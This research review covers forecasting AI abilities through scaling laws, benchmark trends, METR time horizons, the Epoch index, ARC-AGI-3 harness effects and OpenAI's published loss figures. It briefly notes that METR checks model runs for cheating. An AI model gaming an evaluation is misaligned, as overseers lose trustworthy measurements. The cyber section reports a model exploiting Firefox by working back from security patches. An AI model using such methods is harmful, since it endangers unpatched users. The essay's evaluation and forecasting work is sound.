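Stable scores are also weak evidence about abilities that the models have not begun to acquire. Madaan and colleagues stopped their ten runs after 210 billion tokens, when the models still scored at chance on MMLU in its usual format. They trained one larger model, with 13 billion parameters, for longer, and its score jumped at about 800 billion tokens. Nobody repeated that run, so it is unknown whether the score would have jumped at the same point with another seed.

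Two other results suggest that size alone does not remove the effect of chance. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that accuracy varied by 2–4% between training runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models. He argues that training depends more on luck when the data contains too few problems of intermediate difficulty. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two finetuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, identical except for the seed, scored 56.2 and 35.6 on logic questions. But the weaker model failed to put its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% for the other, so much of the gap may come from formatting. Both runs also started from the same pretrained model, so the comparison does not measure the effect of chance in pretraining.

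For any one task, the randomness probably shrinks once models are well past the minimum size. In Zhao's counting experiment, the group of failed runs vanished at the largest sizes, though in the addition experiment it did not. But a larger model may also be close to the threshold for harder tasks, where luck could matter just as it did for small models on simple tasks. Testing this would require repeated training runs at the scale where a difficult ability first appears. Zhao and colleagues studied small models because using many seeds is too expensive at large scales, and developers rarely repeat their largest runs.

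## 2025–2026: how well forecasts from small models held up

Many of the successful forecasts of 2023 and 2024 were for tests on which small models already had some success. Researchers later asked how often scores on a wider range of tests follow a regular trend, and whether better measurements of small models could improve forecasts.

### How many tasks follow a simple trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed the data behind Gadre and colleagues' 2024 forecasts. Gadre's team had tested its models on 46 tasks but forecast an average over only 17. Lourie and colleagues examined all 46 and counted a task as predictable if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential that Gadre's team had used for the average.

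Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On some of the other 28, scores fell or changed direction as the loss improved. On others, scores were very noisy or showed no trend. On the rest, called breakthrough tasks in the paper, scores followed an S-curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat part.

Lourie's team checked only whether one simple kind of formula described models that already existed, so the 39% is not a success rate for forecasts. A breakthrough task fails this check, but the two-step method of 2024 might still work on it because that method fits an S-curve.

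The count also depends on which models researchers test. Ten of the tasks were also tested on a second collection of models, trained by Magnusson and colleagues, and scores on at least three followed a different pattern. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's data but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ scores showed no trend in Magnusson's data because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared over the wider range in Gadre's data. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might also look regular with more models or a different question format.

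Even the choice of text used to measure the loss can reverse a conclusion. Gadre's team trained some models on C4, a collection of web text, and others on RedPajama, a broader collection. At equal loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When Lourie's team compared the same models and scores at equal loss on program code, the C4 models appeared to do better. A plausible reason is that training on the code in RedPajama lowers the loss on code without helping much with conversation. Lourie's team concludes that developers have to check for a regular trend in their own setting before relying on one.

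### Flat scores on mathematics questions

If scores stay flat, either scale does not help with the task or none of the models is large enough yet. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, interprets one such case as a ceiling. The main results come from seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Over this 240-fold range, the loss on mathematics questions from MMLU fell by 31%, but accuracy stayed between 19.2% and 20.4%. Arithmetic accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%. Five Pythia models showed the same pattern. Marín concludes that scaling beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters helps little on knowledge-intensive tasks in these families.

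The evidence for a ceiling is weak. The questions cover school and college mathematics and abstract algebra, which require reasoning as well as knowledge. Guessing would score 25%, so the flat line shows only that none of these models could do the task. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla beat chance on MMLU only in versions with 70 billion parameters or more, so a series that stops at 30 billion could easily end before the rise.

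The measurements are also rough. The test had 250 questions, so the score of a model that guesses typically varies by about 3 points. In another experiment in the same paper, two of the OPT models started with MMLU scores of 50% and 44%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and leaves open whether the pattern holds for other models.

### Poorly tuned small models

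Small models can also give misleading trends when researchers train them poorly. In the 2026 paper *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues examined the effect of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters using many random combinations of settings, fitted a scaling law to the best results, and tested it on models with up to 268 million parameters. The largest test model was eight times the size of the largest model in the fit, and would take about 64 times as much compute to train if the training data grew in proportion.

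With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit one. A law appeared at 64 combinations but extrapolated poorly. It became accurate only at 256, far more than most researchers try.

Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would all miss that range 72% of the time with the smaller model and 27% with the larger one. Too little tuning therefore makes small models look worse than they should, which distorts the slope of the curve.

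Tuning does not remove the uncertainty about the floor, the loss that remains however large the model gets, and this uncertainty can change which of two designs looks better. Lourie's team compared two positions, called pre-norm and post-norm, for a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Post-norm appeared to do better at sizes beyond those tested when the team allowed each design its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they used the same floor for both. The researchers preferred pre-norm, partly because it did better near the sizes they had measured.

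All of these are forecasts of loss. Lourie and colleagues use them to compare designs trained on the same data, and do not claim to predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

### Making the test easier by degrees

An ordinary forecast of a task score fails when every small model scores near zero, because many different S-curves fit those scores. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the models measured amounts of help. One kind of hint puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, reworded to avoid revealing the final answer. Another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, called logit mixing, a stronger model influences the choice of each token.

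More help raised scores smoothly, much as more training compute did. The researchers could therefore fit a single curve to both:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

*C* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, *H* is the amount of help, and the three *β* constants come from the fit. The full version also allows a floor above zero and a ceiling below 100%. To forecast a large model's score on the original test, the researchers enter its compute and set *H* to zero.

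Here is an invented example with *β₁* = 1.5, *β₂* = 6 and *β₃* = −34.5.

| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | A quarter of the solution | Half of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ (measured) | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| 10²⁰ (measured) | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 50% | 82% | 95% |

Without hints, the two small models are hard to tell apart on a test of a few hundred questions. Given half the solution, they score 5% and 18%, which shows how steeply the score rises with compute. Comparing the columns shows that giving a model half the solution raises its score as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. These two facts are enough to forecast the large model's score without hints.

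The main test used Delphi, an open series of pretrained models with compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Van Adrichem's team applied logit mixing to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP and forecast the largest model's GSM8K score to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. The forecast from an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² FLOP.

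Repeating the small runs with different random seeds made the forecasts much more accurate. Across nine forecasts, each using a different number of small models, the average error was 3.3 points when results were averaged over all available seeds, usually three per budget, and 10.2 points when only the original run at each budget was used. This is direct evidence that chance variation between runs can make forecasts based on one run per size less accurate.

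The team also tested the two simpler kinds of hint on families of finished models from Qwen and Gemma. On AIME, a competition mathematics test, an ordinary curve through the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score near 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model. That model scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

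These comparisons probably make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. The researchers chose the shape of the curve after seeing how whole families behaved, including the large models. Their main comparison also leaves out families in which every model scored above zero, which provide more useful data for fitting an ordinary curve. Only Delphi is a true series of models trained with one recipe.

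The method also requires a worked solution to every problem, or a stronger model that can supply hints. Very weak models can't make much use of a written hint. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% on GSM8K even when the prompt contained the entire reworded solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope that hints will help safety teams anticipate dangerous abilities, but they did not test this.

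### Forecasting with fewer questions

Testing many models can be expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000. In *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), Truong, Tu and colleagues use a method from educational testing to reduce the number of questions needed. The team includes Schaeffer and Koyejo, who argued in 2023 that metrics create many of the apparent jumps.

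The method, item response theory, estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each test taker. The chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *z* is the question's difficulty, and *d* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *d* = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3.

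Once earlier models' results have established how difficult each question is, a tester can estimate a new model's ability from a few questions near its level, since questions that are far too easy or too hard reveal little. Truong and colleagues found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so they can extend the line to a larger model and calculate its expected score. They also use the probability a model gives to the correct option, which carries more information than whether its answer was right.

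They tested the method on models trained on 25 different mixtures of text, with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters. After estimating the difficulties from five of the mixtures, they used small models to forecast how the other 20 would rank at 1 billion parameters. They used 50 questions from each of ten benchmarks, or 500 of the 37,682 available. (The paper's claim of a 99.9% reduction would fit 50 questions in total. Using 500 is a reduction of 98.7%.)

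The rankings were about as accurate as those from the best ordinary method on MMLU and both ARC tests, and more accurate on four others. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the method found no useful trend, which the team attributes to the questions being too similar in difficulty to separate the models. The results show that a developer can choose between training mixtures with less compute, but they do not give an error in percentage points for the larger model's score. The method also can't be used on a new test until other models have taken it.

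### Post-training and the horizontal axis

Forecasts usually predict scores from pretraining compute, or from a loss that depends on it. This works if models with the same pretraining compute get similar scores. Post-training weakens that link, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics without changing its pretraining compute. The model may score higher still if it generates a longer chain of reasoning.

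Repeated attempts have a similar effect if a program can check the answers and pick out a correct one. The same amount of pretraining compute can therefore lead to many different scores, depending on what the developer and the user do afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues allowed for this variety by fitting S-curves to the best scores at each level of compute. They used thousands of post-trained models and drew each curve so that 98% of the scores should fall below it. On the four benchmarks where the curves stayed accurate, the share of newer models below them stayed within 2 percentage points of 98% from one period, usually three months, to the next. For a model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give attainable scores of 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

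The 2 points are not an error in the score, since a curve that was far too high would also have nearly every model below it. The researchers therefore used a second measure that penalises such curves, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks. They ran these checks only at levels of compute that both periods covered, so the results show that the relationship lasted for some months, but not that it extends to larger models.

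The curve kept rising in mathematics. The researchers estimate the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. That estimate rose from 3% for the earliest models in their data, from 2022, to 94% for the latest, from 2026. A 13-billion-parameter model is less than half the size of the largest one in which Marín saw a ceiling on mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, the estimate for the same size rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead.

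Post-training seems to account for much of this difference, though better pretraining data may also have contributed. Models that had only been pretrained scored close to the best post-trained models with similar compute on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on mathematics and instruction following. A forecast based on pretraining compute is therefore more likely to stay accurate for a test of broad knowledge than for one of mathematical reasoning.

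Khatri and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling curves to reinforcement learning rather than pretraining. A developer using both kinds of curve would need one forecast for the pretrained model and another for how much reinforcement learning adds. The second forecast could fail if the developer changed the training method.

### Predicting a coding agent from its base model

A pretrained model's score on a coding-agent benchmark may reveal little about how well it could do after post-training. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix a real problem in a software project over many steps, using tools to read files and run commands. Before post-training, a model usually fails because it can't operate the tools, so its score is near zero whatever it might achieve later.

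In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) tested base models on one step of a coding task. The team, mostly at NVIDIA, replayed successful attempts by strong agents and ran the project's tests after every change to the code. They treated the first change that made the tests pass as the decisive step. They then gave each base model the record of everything before that step and measured the probability it assigned to the successful change, whether it could pick that change out of four options, and whether any of its own attempts at the step passed the tests.

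The researchers compared ten base models with the post-trained versions that developers had released. When the recorded attempts came from DeepSWE, a separate benchmark, the three measures had rank correlations with SWE-bench Verified of 0.964, 0.867 and 0.951, where 1 means the same order. Swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in a ranking of ten models gives 0.964. The base models' scores on HumanEval, whose problems OpenAI had used for its GPT-4 forecast, had a correlation of −0.394, so they tended to put the models in the wrong order.

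The comparison reflects both the quality of the base models and differences in how each company post-trained and tested them. Yu and colleagues therefore finetuned three of the base models in the same way. The models' ranking stayed the same, but they scored 7 to 10 points below the published results for the developers' own versions. Even if a base model's rank is predictable, its final score depends on what happens after pretraining.

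Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the ten-model comparison only ranks the models. The method also requires another agent to have solved the tasks already. It can help a developer choose a base model to post-train, but it can't predict an ability that no existing agent has.

### How far forecasts now reach

The numerical results apply to particular tests, and most come from models whose scores the researchers already had or could easily obtain.

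| What researchers forecast | Distance beyond the models in the fit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight multiple-choice tests (the 2024 model ladder) | About 80 to 200 times the compute | Average error of about 4 points |
| GSM8K, with hints from a stronger model | 1,000 times the compute | Error under 3 points |
| GSM8K, with the same kind of hints and fewer small models | About 3,000 times the compute | Error of 6.6 points |
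| Best attainable scores on six benchmarks | The next period, at similar compute | Stable on four, least reliable on mathematics |
| Order of ten coding agents | From base model to post-trained agent | Rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.96 |

Forecasts for knowledge tests and school mathematics can therefore be accurate to within about 3 to 7 points over a hundredfold to several-thousandfold increase in compute, if the small models are trained carefully and the large one follows the same recipe. Larger errors are still common on individual tests. For example, the 2024 ladder's forecast for ARC-Challenge was off by 17%. None of these studies forecast a coding agent's actual score before its base model existed.

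## 2025–2026: steady trends across many tasks, surprises on single ones

Forecasting a large model's abilities from small models requires knowing how the developer will train the large one, which outsiders rarely know. They can instead forecast by date, plotting each leading model's result against its release date and extending the line. The date stands in for everything that improves over time, including scale, training data, post-training and tools. But the trend doesn't show why an ability appears, and it can bend when any of those inputs changes.

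### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model runs, and models usually finish faster than people do.

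The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each model six times on every task, looks for cheating, and fits an S-curve to the results, which one can write as

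P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half), and *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread, gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. The two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.8, and success rates of 89% on ten-minute tasks and 26% on eight-hour ones.

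Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and by November 2026 the usual estimate of the doubling time was four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3 each year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 8.

In May 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longest tasks in METR's original suite took people about 16 hours (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR, 2025). If a model succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks, the point where its success curve falls to 50% lies beyond the data, and a few results can move that point a long way. METR's update of 20 November, *AI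 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same.

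Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore increase its time horizon tenfold much more easily from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It applies the item response formula that Truong and colleagues used for single questions to whole benchmarks. Each model's ability is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, which sets how sharply the expected benchmark score rises with ECI score. Epoch AI estimates the scores, difficulties and steepnesses together. A model gets a higher ECI score by doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts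 as harder if capable models do badly on it. This lets Epoch AI compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then the highest score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score would have reached about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that the result is "just one data point".

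Epoch AI finds that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's horizons by 40% that October, so forecasts that extended the earlier trends would have been too low. An index built from one coding benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that test's conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools, but adds that the earlier data covers only about a year.

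Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has constant-sized units like degrees Celsius. If he is right, a straight-line trend in the index does not show that ability itself grows steadily. The index can still be used to forecast benchmark scores, because that requires only a stable relation between the index and the scores.

### Why a total can be smoother than its parts

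Suppose 100 tasks are each solved for the first time on dates that are unrelated and spread evenly over 50 months. The total rises by about two tasks a month. A forecaster can predict that about 50 tasks will be solved after 25 months, and will typically be off by about 5. For any one task, the forecaster can give only a 50% chance that it will be solved by then. The total is predictable because tasks solved early offset those solved late, much as the quantization model explains a smooth loss curve by many small steps.

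This stops working when many tasks depend on the same missing skill. If 40 of the 100 tasks require a web browser, a model that learns to use one may solve all 40 at once.

METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Its average success rate, near 50%, was therefore far from its success rate on most of the individual tasks.

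A benchmark score can also rise quickly while the index rises slowly because, as Epoch AI points out, a small gain in the index makes a large difference where the benchmark's curve is steep. With a hypothetical steepness of 0.4, a model that went from five points below a benchmark's difficulty to five points above it would raise its score from 12% to 88%. At 14 points a year, that would take less than nine months. With a steepness of 0.1, the same gain would raise the score only from 38% to 62%.

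### ARC-AGI-3

The largest benchmark surprise of 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the games. The benchmark also compares the number of actions a player needs with the median person's.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. These scores fit a fast but steady climb along an S-curve, on which the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line. It rose by about 4.5 between March and July and by 1.4 in the next six weeks, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. A forecaster could not have drawn that curve in March, because a single set of scores near zero gave no slope. By July, extending the curve would have given a score of about two thirds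 for early September, although it is easier to trust a curve through two points after seeing the third.

Some of the published difference in scores comes from the harness rather than the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software that surrounds a model and controls its tools and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations.

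| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%, so better elicitation alone can produce a change as large as many reported jumps. The rise from March to September on the Standard harness reflects better models. But those models came from two companies and differed in training and possibly in size, so the scores can't show how much scale contributed.

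ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they solved. But Astra, using the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize describes a nearly binary pattern in which a leading model plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands the rules. This may help explain why scores rose so fast, since all the games require the same skill, working out unfamiliar rules.

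### Cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded its trend for cyber tasks. This doesn't show that increased scale caused a jump in ability, because developers also change post-training and tools between releases.

Epoch tested a more specific ability in November. When developers publish a security fix, an attacker can work backwards from it to find the flaw before users install the update. According to Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, used this method to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Such attacks had previously required considerable expertise or special access to leading models.

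Epoch could not repeat the attack on Chrome, but says that better prompting or a stronger model might succeed. The model it tested may therefore have the ability, even though the test did not elicit it. The Firefox result does not show when the ability first appeared, because an earlier open model might also have passed if someone had run the test.

### Forecasts that were too low or too high

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Some people who follow the field closely also underestimated it. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models'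 performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. A trend by date can therefore steepen even if compute keeps growing at the same rate. Part of the surprise arose because outsiders couldn't see unreleased models. Zvi notes that progress across public models could look steady apart from a jump at Mythos, and that including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR warned that the index behind these figures covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.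 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

Other forecasts were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was little more than a quarter of that. Horizons had grown about 50% faster that year than they had historically, but without any very large jump. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress from the AI Futures Project, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench rises from about 64% to 85% by the end of that August. A commenter replying to tdo put the actual score at 75%, a gain about half as large as the scenario's.

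The gap looks wider on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on such work grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend implied.

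His comparison is good evidence against applying METR's horizons directly to office work, but weaker evidence that progress has slowed. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program checks the answers, while OpenAI's tasks depend on what its staff choose to delegate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. It also reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, slightly faster than Epoch's long-run figure.

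### From an index to a named ability

A model with a higher overall score can still score lower in a particular field. When GPT-6 Astra first topped the ECI, it scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found the reverse order on software engineering, where Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Differences between tasks within one field can be much larger. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

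Some useful abilities still lag well behind the ECI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two led the ECI. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff did not consider any of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

The index is most useful for predicting an ability that a benchmark already measures and some models already show. Suppose earlier results put a benchmark's difficulty at 180 and its steepness at 0.4. A model with an ECI of 174 should score about 8%. On the current trend, models would reach an ECI of 188 a year later and should then score about 96%. If the true difficulty is 185, the rise comes about four months later than predicted. When every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, as on ARC-AGI-3 in March, the results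 are not enough to estimate the curve relating scores to the index, so even a perfect forecast of the index would not show when scores will rise. For an ability that nobody has tested, there is no such curve.

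## November 2026: OpenAI publishes its loss figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models, measured before post-training. A chart in Jakub Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows them for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for an unreleased internal model. Pachocki argues that loss tracks the general ability that pretraining creates, and that developers should use loss to agree on common limits.

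The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats the figures as natural logarithms, as do the conversions below.

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability on the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
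|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 0.37 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 0.40 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 0.45 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 0.47 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 0.50 to 0.51 | Further abilities that he cannot name |

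Between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open problems, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose by only ten percentage points. In the range where Pachocki expects the next abilities, a model would be about as uncertain of each token as of a coin toss. The theory of loss gives that level of uncertainty no special importance.

The chart plots loss against date and shows a steep drop in 2026. Pachocki attributes most of the drop to long-term research and investment in compute and a smaller part to automation, although he says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute. Without that, outsiders can't fit a scaling law or tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

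### Abilities identified afterwards

By 2023 OpenAI had accurately forecast GPT-4's loss, but Sutskever said that year that nobody could yet predict in fine detail which abilities would appear at a given scale. Three years later Pachocki describes much the same situation, writing that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the abilities in the table would appear at those losses.

In his mathematics example, OpenAI staff had been giving the company's models open problems as one of their tests for more than a year. After they upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to questions that some of them had long thought about appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. OpenAI was tracking the loss and testing for the ability, but it learned that the ability came with this loss only when it saw the results.

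Pachocki has now named a range of losses in advance, which OpenAI's leaders did not do in 2023. However, he says of the next abilities, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is barely a forecast by the standard that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection implies, because it gives a scale but no task or score, so almost any impressive result from a model with a loss of 0.69 would confirm it. He is a little more specific about AI research, where he thinks a sudden run of advances in pretraining methods is conceivable as soon as 2027.

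Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied in a post that thezvi quotes that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted where each ability would fall on the chart's vertical axis. Outsiders had little chance to predict this because OpenAI kept most of these losses private until that day. But Pachocki concedes that OpenAI, which had the figures, hadn't predicted it either.

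### Similar losses, different abilities

On thezvi's reading of the chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. If that reading is right, models with similar losses can have very different abilities. The newsletter concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

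GPT-4.5's loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, the much later model that exceeded the UK AI Security Institute's trend for cyber tasks.

Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss. He says GPT-4's base model could already make good use of such reasoning, and OpenAI later developed ways to elicit it. If he is right, GPT-5.2's extra abilities come from better elicitation from a base model of about the same quality.

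This may be right, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because a new ability can be attributed to pretraining if the loss fell and to elicitation if it did not. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by giving the original GPT-4 base model the same post-training as GPT-5.2. If the result performed much worse than GPT-5.2, the two base models must have differed in some way that loss does not measure.

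The mathematics results are better evidence for a link, because OpenAI had also given earlier models open problems. But the results don't establish a threshold at 0.76. Pachocki does not give the loss of the model used before the upgrade, so the change could have come at any loss between that model's and the newer one's. He does not say whether the newer model also had better post-training or more time to reason. A proof also fails if one step is wrong, so the sudden run of solutions could reflect gradual progress, as Barak's hurdle argument implies.

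thezvi accepts that the sequence of events happened as Pachocki describes but doubts that the lower loss caused it. Losses, post-training methods, tools and budgets for reasoning all improved over the same period, so a chart of any one of them would show new abilities arriving as it improved. The loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found in 2024 are less open to this doubt, because all their models trained on the same data. OpenAI's series has no such controls.

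Some qualities can also get worse as loss falls. thezvi describes a huge improvement in pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, but writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra often fails to grasp what the user wants, even though it solves extremely hard problems. When the model was released, Sam Altman said OpenAI had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". These are impressions rather than measurements, and post-training may be responsible, but the base model's loss alone would have given no hint of these problems.

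### What the chart measures

The losses measure how well the models predict code, which may not represent text in general. Pachocki explains that the chart starts with GPT-3.5 because GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained on text that makes their loss on code a poor guide to their general ability. The same problem could affect later models to a lesser degree, because adding more code to the training data lowers this loss without necessarily improving anything else. Lourie and colleagues had found that changing the text used to measure loss can reverse which of two groups of models looks better at equal loss.

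Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that separately measures a model's fit to 546 kinds of English and code, including posts from the 100 largest Reddit communities. A similar breakdown for OpenAI's models would show whether their loss fell in 2026 across many kinds of text or mostly on code.

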